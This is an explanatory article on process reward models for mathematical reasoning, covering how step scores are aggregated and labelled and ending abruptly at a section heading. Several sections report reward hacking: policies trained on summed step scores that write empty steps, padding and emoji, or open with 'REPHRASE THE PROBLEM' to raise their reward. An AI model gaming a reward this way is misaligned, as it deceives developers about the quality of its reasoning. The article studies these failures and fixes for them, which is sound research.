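# Reward hacking and weak transfer across domains in process reward models

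## What is a process reward model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A process reward model (PRM) is a model or rule that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. Developers use the scores to choose among finished answers, to steer the language model as it writes, and to train it. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps and the final answer together are called a trace. The language model that writes the trace is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing the next action. Here, each action is writing the next step, given the problem and the steps so far.

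There are two other common ways to score a trace. A verifiable reward needs no learned scorer, because a program compares the final answer with a known answer or runs the submitted code against tests. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that reads a whole answer and returns one number, often an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ORMs from PRMs by their inputs and outputs. If p is the problem and τ₁, …, τₙ are the steps, an ORM computes a single score r = R(p, τ₁, …, τₙ). A PRM scores every step given the problem and the steps before it, rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ). In the common design described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each step's score lies between 0 and 1.

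Verifiable rewards take little compute and are hard to dispute, but they require problems with known answers, and they give only one score at the end of a trace that may be long. An ORM can score answers to new problems, but it also gives only one score. PRMs are attractive because they can show where a trace went wrong.

### Three uses of step scores

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N. The policy writes N traces for the same problem, the PRM scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used values of N up to 1,860.

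In guided search, the PRM scores partial traces, and the search program extends the high-scoring ones and drops the rest. This can save a lot of computation, because traces that go wrong early are not completed. But Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that choosing the best candidate after each step raised final-answer error by 1 to 2% compared with ranking whole solutions.

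Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes traces, the PRM scores each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring steps more probable, after which the cycle repeats. The algorithm also needs a credit assignment rule, which determines how much to reinforce each step based on the rewards that follow it. The standard target is the return, the sum of all rewards in the trace, often with later rewards discounted. Uesato and colleagues used a simpler scheme that treated each step as a separate episode. The policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, and the program kept the one with the highest PRM score and continued from it. The policy then learned to imitate the resulting traces.

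Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat ORMs at selection and search when reliable step scores are available. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where they warn of severe reward hacking.

### Turning step scores into one score

To compare two traces, a program has to reduce each list of step scores to a single number, using an aggregation rule. In a constructed example, one trace has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, with a mistake in the third step, and a plainer trace has four steps that all score 0.65.

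| Aggregation rule | Trace with a bad third step (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8) | Plain trace (0.65 four times) | Trace that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.8 | 2.6 | bad third step |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | bad third step |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.65 | plain |
| Product | about 0.13 | about 0.18 | plain |
| Last step | 0.8 | 0.65 | bad third step |

The PRM correctly gave the faulty step a low score, but the aggregation rule determines how much that affects the trace's score. Under the sum and the mean, three good steps offset the bad one. The last-step rule doesn't count the mistake at all, so if the policy repaired the third step and its score rose to 0.9, the trace would still get 0.8. Only the minimum and the product let a single bad step give the whole trace a low score.

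How to combine step scores into one score for the whole trace depends on what the step scores mean. Lightman and colleagues treat each score as the probability that the step is correct, so they multiply the scores to get the probability that every step is correct. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on labels for whether the steps *so far* are correct, so every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect. The last score from such a PRM already covers the whole trace, and a score of 0.8 immediately after a 0.2 would be a contradiction.

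In practice the choice between product and minimum may matter little. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they changed how they treated ambiguous steps, the order flipped, to 77.4% and 77.8%. They did not report results for the sum or the mean. They noted that the product puts longer traces at a slight disadvantage, because each further factor below 1 lowers it. With the sum, every further step with a positive score raises the total, so a model can gain reward by padding its solution. The undiscounted return in reinforcement learning is a sum, so a developer who feeds raw step scores into a standard training algorithm has chosen, perhaps without noticing, a rule under which high scores on good steps can offset a low score on a bad one.

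### Reward hacking

A PRM score is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the true reward, which is what the designer actually wants. The true reward is usually impossible to compute directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy π has expected return J₁(π) under the proxy reward and J₂(π) under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), meaning that switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return.

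Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the reward counts only the attic and bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the reward while lowering the real value of its work. But if the reward counts only the attic, the robot can raise its reward from 0 to 1 by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

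The same test applies to the two traces in the table. Suppose the plain trace is sound, and a policy that always wrote it changes to always writing the trace with the mistake. The mean score rises from 0.65 to 0.70 while the quality of the reasoning falls, so the mean is a hackable proxy. The product of the scores falls, so it passes the test for this pair of policies, but it could fail for other pairs. Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, in environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that a proxy is unhackable over this set only if it gives every policy the same value or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and no realistic PRM does either.

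A hackable reward may never be hacked in practice, because the definition only requires that the two policies exist, and training may never come near them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers one that identifies actual cases of hacking. It starts from a base policy, which for a PRM would naturally be the language model before training. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition fits PRMs well, because a PRM may be accurate on the kind of trace it learned from and lose that accuracy as training moves the policy towards other kinds. Everyday usage is somewhat wider and also covers a policy whose score rises while its reasoning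 does not improve.

Ordinary scoring error differs from exploitation because it can occur without an optimiser. Lightman and colleagues show a trace for a problem about two bags, each holding one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The trace lists five favourable cases out of thirty and gives the answer as 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she moved, so there are ten favourable cases and the answer is 1/3. The PRM scored the faulty step as good. Any imperfect scorer will produce some false positives like this, in which a flawed step or trace gets a good score.

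False positives lead to reward hacking when optimization for high scores selects them. Suppose half of a policy's traces are sound and score 0.90, one in a hundred contains an error but scores 0.95, and the rest are flawed and score low. A single sample is sound 50% of the time. Best-of-10 selects a sound trace about 90% of the time because it discards the low-scoring traces. Best-of-100 uses the same PRM but selects a sound trace only about 37% of the time, because a hundred samples will probably include at least one of the overrated traces, which score highest.

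Lightman and colleagues saw a mild version of this with their ORM. On the easiest fifth of their problems, its accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, which they attributed to incorrect traces that it happened to score highly. Their PRM's accuracy held steady on the same samples, one of several results that raised hopes for step-level scoring.

### Why researchers expected step-level feedback to be safer

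The original worry was that a policy rewarded only for its final answer could reach that answer through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They defined trace error as the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning trace contains at least one wrong step, and had human raters check 200 such problems per model. A policy trained only on whether its final answers were right had a trace error of 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for a policy trained to imitate full human solutions. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. One trace, on a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, contains the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrives at the right number.

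These figures are noisy. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%, and the 11.4% as low as 4.8% or as high as 18.0%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to flag a mistake. The experiment also did not favour PRMs in particular. When a learned reward model was used in both training and selection, on top of imitating human solutions, trace error fell to 3.8% for the PRM and 3.4% for the ORM, a difference too small to rank them. The ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels more often than they matched its own training labels (85% against 77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The gap they measured is still a concern for verifiable rewards.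 Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that rewarding a checkable answer while ignoring the steps encourages guessing and fabricated reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues also make an argument about tampering, which means corrupting the source of one's own feedback. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators judge each action on its own, the assistant gets no reward for the later benefits of such a nudge, so training does not select for it. This argument is sound for the later effects of a step, but it does not rule out a step whose wording immediately earns an undeserved score.

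Lightman and colleagues then made the case at a larger scale and on harder problems, from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics. They hired people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM built from OpenAI's GPT-4 with these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent school-level science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8%, and a majority vote over the sampled answers 61.3%. The large PRM and ORM had different training data, so the type of supervision may not explain the whole gap between them. A smaller experiment that varied only that also favored the PRM.

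Lightman and colleagues argued that a PRM is safer because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", whereas an outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour, and because it encourages reasoning people can follow. Their PRM also performed better, so in their view developers would give up nothing by choosing the safer method. But they used the PRM only to select among the traces of a fixed policy, and deliberately left reinforcement learning to later work. Their evidence therefore concerns how well a PRM ranks the traces a policy already writes, and has little bearing on what a policy would write if its training depended on the score. The claim about proxies is also open to doubt, because a learned step score is itself a proxy for good reasoning.

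### The heuristic behind a step score

No program can reliably decide whether an arbitrary step of informal reasoning is good, so every PRM relies on a proxy for step quality that can be applied at scale. The proxy may be a criterion learned from labels, which people or automatic methods supply, or a rubric, which is a hand-written list of criteria. Both kinds of proxy can be hacked, and the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues covers both.

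Even careful human labels depend on what counts as a good step. The raters of Uesato and colleagues marked the first step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues instead told labellers to call a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, fitting in its context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Requiring steps to be easy to verify helps the labeller, but a valid step that is hard to check could fail this standard. Separating neutral from positive steps also caused problems. Early in the data collection, labellers often met long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but came little closer to an answer. For the final scores, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive. This gave the best results when selecting solutions, but it also meant that a correct step that made no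 progress could score as well as one that did.

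## Where do the criteria for a good step come from, and what do they miss?

A PRM learns to predict its labels, so it also learns the labelling method's mistakes. Human labels come closest to what designers usually want, because a person reads each step and decides whether it is valid. But people overlook errors, and human labels are so expensive that they cover only a narrow range of material. For example, the steps in PRM800K all come from GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Math-Shepherd* that a PRM trained on these labels may do worse on solutions by other language models, which write differently.

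### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the human labeller with random sampling, which is why people call the results Monte Carlo labels. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a language model called the completer takes the trace up to and including that step and writes N independent continuations. A program then compares their final answers a₁, …, a_N with the known answer a*. There are two ways to turn the results into a label y:

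- **Hard estimate:** y = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and y = 0 otherwise.
- **Soft estimate:** y = (the number of aⱼ that equal a*) / N.

Wang, Li and colleagues used N = 8 to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 6, and a trace contains the step "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48". The second product should be 42. Five of eight completions add 60 and 48 and answer 108. The other three recompute 7 × 6 and reach the right answer, 102. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375, and the hard label is 1, or "good", although the step is wrong.

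A wrong step is more likely to get a "good" hard label as the number of completions, N, grows. If each completion repairs the step with probability q, the step is labeled "good" with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.1, that is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues compared their labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less accurate at larger N, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels got closer to the human labels as N grew, but a PRM trained on them performed about as well as one trained on hard labels.

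The opposite error happens when a step is sound but the completer can't finish the solution from it. Suppose the task is to add 1/(k(k+1)) for every k from 1 to 99, and a step rewrites each term as 1/k − 1/(k+1). The step is correct and almost solves the problem, because nearly everything cancels and leaves 99/100. But a weak completer that tries to add the fractions one by one may fail all eight times, so both labels are 0. A stronger completer might succeed every time and give the same step a 1. The label therefore depends on the completer's ability, and training a policy on such labels discourages methods that the completer can't use.

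Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels. They also found that labels were markedly worse when the completer's training data left out the questions being labelled, which is a problem for anyone labelling new material.

The labels were still useful for training. Reinforcement learning with the PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Before this training, choosing among 256 answers with the PRM solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After it, the majority vote did better, solving 42.3% compared with 41.1% for the PRM. Wang, Li and colleagues think the PRM was too weak to supervise the improved policy. Reward hacking could produce the same pattern, and final-answer accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

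### Judge models and hand-written rules

A judge model is a language model that reads a solution and marks which steps are wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and prompted it to check each paragraph in turn, stopping at the first error. Unlike Monte Carlo labelling, this doesn't require a known answer, but the label only records whether the judge flagged a mistake.

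Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, also tested the judge on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The judge found the error in 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 36.6% of flawed solutions to the much harder Omni-MATH problems. It correctly passed more than 90% of the sound solutions in both sets, so it mostly errs by approving bad steps. The problem is smaller with a better judge such as OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, which found 88.9% of the errors in the GSM8K solutions and 74.8% in the Omni-MATH solutions.

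Hand-written rules require fewer resources than either method. A rule might reward numbered steps, a minimum length or words such as "therefore". These are all features of presentation, so a policy can satisfy the rules by changing the layout, padding the text or inserting the word, without changing its reasoning.

Rules about content are harder to satisfy this way, but they also have gaps. Wang, Li and colleagues tested an earlier rule that marks a step correct if its number matches a number in any step of a reference solution. Its labels were 75.0% accurate, compared with 85.0% for Monte Carlo labels from a 13-billion-parameter completer. The rule rejects steps from a valid alternative method if their intermediate numbers differ from the reference, and accepts steps that reach a matching number through the wrong operation. Formal verification avoids both errors by checking the logic itself,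 but it only works for reasoning that can be written in a formal language. Zheng and colleagues cite one such system, FOVER, which labels steps with tools such as Z3 and Isabelle.

### Which labels train the best PRM?

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on human, judge and Monte Carlo labels. They used the same 860,000 solutions for the judge labels and their own Monte Carlo labels, so any difference between those two PRMs comes from the labels. The human labels came from PRM800K, so the PRM trained on them also differs from the other two in its training solutions.

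They tested each PRM on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the percentage of error-free solutions that it accepts.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
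| Monte Carlo (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at detecting errors, and it used the least data. But on best-of-8 it came third, while the PRM trained on the larger Monte Carlo dataset came first. The best-of-8 differences were small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs.

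The two Monte Carlo PRMs failed differently on Omni-MATH. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 95.0% of sound solutions but found only 4.0% of the errors. The other found 12.1% of the errors but wrongly flagged almost half of the sound solutions. Completers that can't reach the correct answer from sound steps on hard problems would produce this second pattern, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

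Best-of-N tests can overrate a PRM because they only check whether the selected solution has the right final answer. Human annotators working with Zhang and colleagues found that many right answers came from flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may select one with a wrong answer instead, and so do worse on the test than a PRM that misses the flaw.

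ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. This casts doubt on an earlier result from Wang, Li and colleagues, who reported that their Math-Shepherd labels beat PRM800K on MATH but measured this with best-of-N, which checks only the final answer.

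Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-N may end up with something close to an ORM. In four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so under the minimum rule its score often became the score for the whole response.

To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set of judge labels. A larger version of the same method produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM with an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%. The filter can't catch a wrong step that the judge misses and the completer repairs.

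They also tried requiring more than one of the eight completions to succeed before calling a step good. Every stricter threshold made the PRM worse on both tests. Accepting the occasional wrong step, like the one in the 17 × 6 example, apparently hurt the PRM less than rejecting more sound steps.

### Correctness, success and progress

According to Zhang and colleagues, Monte Carlo labels are weak because they estimate whether the solution will succeed later, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge whether a step is correct. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for a third target, how much the step changes the chance of success.

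Let s be the problem and the steps so far, and let a be the next step. Q(s, a) is the probability that a given policy reaches the right answer after taking step a. A soft Monte Carlo label estimates this probability. V(s) is the same probability before the step. Progress is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. The constructed example below starts from a 0.60 chance of success.

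| Next step | Is it correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Makes a slip that is often repaired later | no | 0.375 | −0.225 |
| Starts a sound method that the policy can't finish | yes | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Reaches the right answer by an invalid argument | no | 1.00 | +0.40 |

A policy can exploit a reward for correctness by writing true but useless steps, such as restatements of the problem, especially if the step scores are added up.

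A reward for likely success has a similar weakness, because a step gets credit for the good position it started from. Setlur and colleagues saw a policy exploit this when they rewarded each step partly by how likely a strong second policy was to succeed after it. The trained policy began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which earned a positive reward because the strong policy could still solve the problem afterwards. Similar failures appeared across several training runs. Correct solutions would have earned more, but the policy never returned to producing them during training.

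A reward for progress gives nothing for rephrasing, since the chance of success is the same before and after. But it still rewards the case in the last row of the table, because progress depends only on reaching the right final answer, and an invalid argument that gets there receives the same reward as a valid one. Setlur and colleagues accept this because, in their view, step rewards exist to improve final accuracy, and a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps along the way. In practice, a learned model has to estimate progress, and a policy could also exploit errors in those estimates.

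Progress is useful in search because it separates the quality of a step from the quality of its starting point. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.65, and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that scores steps only by the resulting chance of success would rank the first higher, even though it made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues score each step as Q + αA, where Q is the chance of success, A is progress, and the constant α sets the weight on progress.

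Some process reward models measure a step's progress with a separate policy, the prover. If the policy being trained were its own prover, the update would be the same as with outcome rewards alone. Almost any step leads to failure with a very weak prover and success with a very strong one, so neither is useful for distinguishing good steps from bad.

One way to build a prover is to give the original policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. A chance of success Q then becomes 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the original policy has a 0.10 chance of success after a bad step and a 0.30 chance after a good one, a gap of 0.20. With K = 4, the chances become 0.34 and 0.76, and the gap roughly doubles to 0.42. With K = 32, both are above 0.96 and the gap nearly disappears. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 did better than K = 2 or K = 32.

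On MATH, search with this combined score was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, it improved accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM and needed five to six times fewer samples. These experiments measured final answers, so they support the idea that scoring steps by progress helps models solve more problems, but they don't show that the reasoning became sounder.

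The choice of target also affects how to combine the step scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo scores should not be multiplied, because each one already estimates the whole trace's chance of success. They recommend using the last score, which worked best for the Monte Carlo PRMs in their main comparison. Their supplementary results are less clear. The public Math-Shepherd PRM scored 64.1% with the last score, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum.

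### Why PRMs approve too many wrong steps

A wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake, so step labels are mostly positive. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. They argue that, because of this imbalance, standard training, which scores each step separately against its label, produces models that tend to approve plausible mistakes.

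Their main example is the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. On PRMBench, a benchmark for detecting errors in individual steps, it accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones. Another PRM in their comparison, ReasonEval-7B, accepted 78.8% of the incorrect steps. GenPRM-7B had the opposite problem, rejecting 73.9% of the incorrect steps but accepting only 52.3% of the correct ones.

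Agrawal and colleagues also argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, meaning sound steps or traces that a PRM rejects. They prove a version of this for best-of-N with a PRM that simply accepts or rejects each trace. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the share of flawed traces that the PRM accepts, and β the share of sound traces that it rejects. As N grows, the probability of selecting a sound trace approaches

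p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

This limit equals 1 when there are no false positives, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. False positives keep the limit below 1, however many samples are drawn. For example, with p = 0.3, α = 0.2 and β = 0, the limit is 68%.

The contrast is less sharp when a PRM makes both kinds of error, as real ones do. If the PRM in this example also rejects half of the sound traces, the limit falls from 68% to 52%. The proof also does not cover reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues note that a common training objective makes a step's probability grow exponentially with its score, so a small overestimate can have a large effect. But under that objective, the relative probability of two steps depends on the difference between their scores, so underrating the correct step does as much damage as overrating the wrong one by the same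 amount.

The proposed training method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. It minimises −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the correct and incorrect steps and σ is the logistic function, so the PRM learns to rank the correct step higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Treating later steps from the same solution as incorrect next steps at an earlier point raised the total to about 220,000. Training started with easy pairs and moved to hard ones.

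PRISM cut the false positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. If whole traces had the same error rates, this trade would still be worthwhile by the formula above. On ProcessBench, however, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The F1 score on the MATH problems was 77.2 before and 77.0 after the last reported round of training.

The method could teach the PRM to penalise valid shortcuts, because a later step may be true but early. It also discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because they make training unstable. This could limit the method, since these pairs are the clearest cases of the bias it is meant to fix.

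The experiments don't establish that label imbalance is the cause. The imbalance figures describe PRM800K, but the released PRM learned from Zhang and colleagues' filtered labels. Agrawal and colleagues also continued its training with the standard objective on 132,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect step. These labels were balanced, yet the false positive rate fell only to 67.0%. Most of PRISM's improvement seems to come from training the PRM to compare steps.

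Agrawal and colleagues used each PRM as the reward to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, with mixed results. Accuracy was higher with PRISM than with the original PRM on GSM8K (42.5% versus 31.2%) and on 500 MATH problems (15.8% versus 14.2%), but slightly lower on Minerva (5.9% versus 6.3%) and on a set of olympiad problems (4.0% versus 5.0%).

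## What do policies do when they are trained on step scores?

Training on step scores can make an initially rare kind of step the norm if the PRM scores it highly. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed account of this.

They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on mathematics problems with known answers. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. A trace earned a verifiable reward if its final answer was right, and PRM scores for its steps on top. Training maximised the average of

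α(r₁ + … + r_K) + C − βD,

where r_k is the reward for step k, C is the reward for a correct answer, D measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and α and β are weights. A correct answer was worth 5 points, and α was 1.

Gao and colleagues found that training with the verifiable reward alone raised the policy's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%, and adding an ORM's score left it at 30.6%. When they added PRM scores instead, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, less than half its level before training.

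The traces show why. On a problem that asks for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, the policy wrote steps with no mathematics in them, such as "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers." and "Solve.", which the PRM scored at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93. Later steps are just single words and an emoji, and the trace's total return is 146.42. Each step can add at most 1, so the trace must have well over a hundred steps, and the 5 points for a correct answer are small by comparison.

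The labels probably explain the high scores. Gao and colleagues used hard Monte Carlo labels with eight completions, and a line such as "Understand pattern." usually gets a good label because the completer can still solve the problem after it. The PRM gave the emptiest steps low scores, 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing", but because the rewards were summed, even these steps raised the total.

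Simple corrections did not solve the problem. Standardising the step scores only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues also tested corrections on artificial traces, which they made by padding a solution to a word problem with lines such as "Step done.", copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. A fixed penalty per step still gave the first two kinds of padding a higher return than the original solution. Dividing the scores by the number of steps gave the third kind a higher return than the original if the last sentence was repeated enough times.

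### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit what a trace can earn. Let s_k be the PRM's score for step k. The Clip rule sets a threshold η and replaces each score with

r_k = min(s_k − η, 0).

A step at or above the threshold earns nothing, and a weaker step costs something, so padding can never raise the return.

The Delta rule pays for the difference between neighbouring scores. In a trace with K steps,

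- r_k = s_k − s_{k+1} for k < K − 1,
- r_{K−1} = s_{K−1},
- r_K = 0.

The last step gets no process reward because the answer check already covers it. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from step k onwards, all the later scores cancel:

(s_k − s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} − s_{k+2}) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s_k.

The return for each step before the last is therefore αs_k + C. In the constructed example below, the threshold for Clip is 0.8, and the returns leave out the reward for a correct answer.

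| Step | PRM score | Return from raw scores | Return with Clip | Return with Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy added ten more steps that each scored 0.9, the raw return from step 1 would rise from 3.3 to 12.3. The Clip and Delta returns from step 1 would not change.

Delta removes the incentive to write more steps, but at any point in the trace, an empty step that scores 0.98 still earns more than a substantive step that scores 0.90. Clip gives both steps the same reward because both score above the threshold. But its step rewards are all zero or negative, so apart from the reward for a correct answer, the safest trace has very few steps.

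Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct reached 30.6% accuracy with the verifiable reward alone, 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Gao and colleagues then trained six models with both Clip and Delta, three with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. When each model wrote its most probable answer, adding the adjusted step scores changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with the verifiable reward alone. For example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct went from 60.1% to 60.5%. When the models sampled their answers at random, accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

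The largest improvement in the results came mostly from the verifiable reward, not the PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 52.8% to 81.2% on sampled answers, but the verifiable reward alone took it to 80.0%. Gao and colleagues attribute the model's low starting score to strange characters it tended to produce when sampling. Clip and Delta stopped the PRM from ruining training, but the PRM still added very little.

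### Replacing the sum with the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the credit assignment rule for reward hacking. They note that developers typically select answers by the minimum step score but train policies on the sum. Their method, PURE, also uses the minimum in training.

The usual return from step t is

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where γ ≤ 1 is the discount factor. For the minimum form, let w be the step with the lowest score in a trace of n steps. Then

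- G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) = r_w if t ≤ w,
- G_t = 0 if t > w.

The steps before the worst one get the same score as it does, because they led the policy to write it. Later steps get nothing, because they can't change the lowest score.

Standard training code adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues left the code alone and transformed the rewards:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

The fraction is a softmax weight, which is largest for the lowest score. Lowering the temperature T increases that score's share of the weight. As T approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and every other step's weight approaches 0. In this limit, with γ = 1, the transformed rewards from step t onward sum to r_w if the worst step is at step t or later, and to 0 if it came earlier. This sum is the minimum-form return.

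In the constructed trace below, the policy writes three steps of general thinking, which the PRM scores highly, and then two wrong solution steps. The last column shows the transform's output at T = 0.1, the temperature used in training.

| Step | PRM score | Summed return | Minimum-form return | Return with T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| 2, thinking | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
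| 3, thinking | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| 4, wrong solution step | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| 5, wrong solution step | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.05 |

The trace fails, but the summed return is positive for the first two steps, so training makes the early thinking more probable and the attempted solution less probable. The minimum form makes all four steps up to the worst error less probable. In practice, the algorithm generates eight traces per problem and subtracts from each trace's returns a baseline calculated from the other seven, so the effect on a step depends on whether its return exceeds that baseline.

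The minimum also keeps returns within the range of the scores. If scores run from −1 to 1, a 20-step trace can have a summed return anywhere from −20 to 20, but its minimum-form return stays between −1 and 1.

The drawback of this stability is that the sound thinking steps in the example get the same −0.6 as the mistake. Cheng and colleagues see this as reasonable, since a verifiable reward also discourages every step of a trace with a wrong answer. A more serious problem is that the policy could stop after step 3. Stopping there would raise the summed return from 1.4 to 2.4 and the minimum from −0.6 to 0.8, so both rules reward a policy for not attempting a solution that it might get wrong.

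### What the minimum achieved

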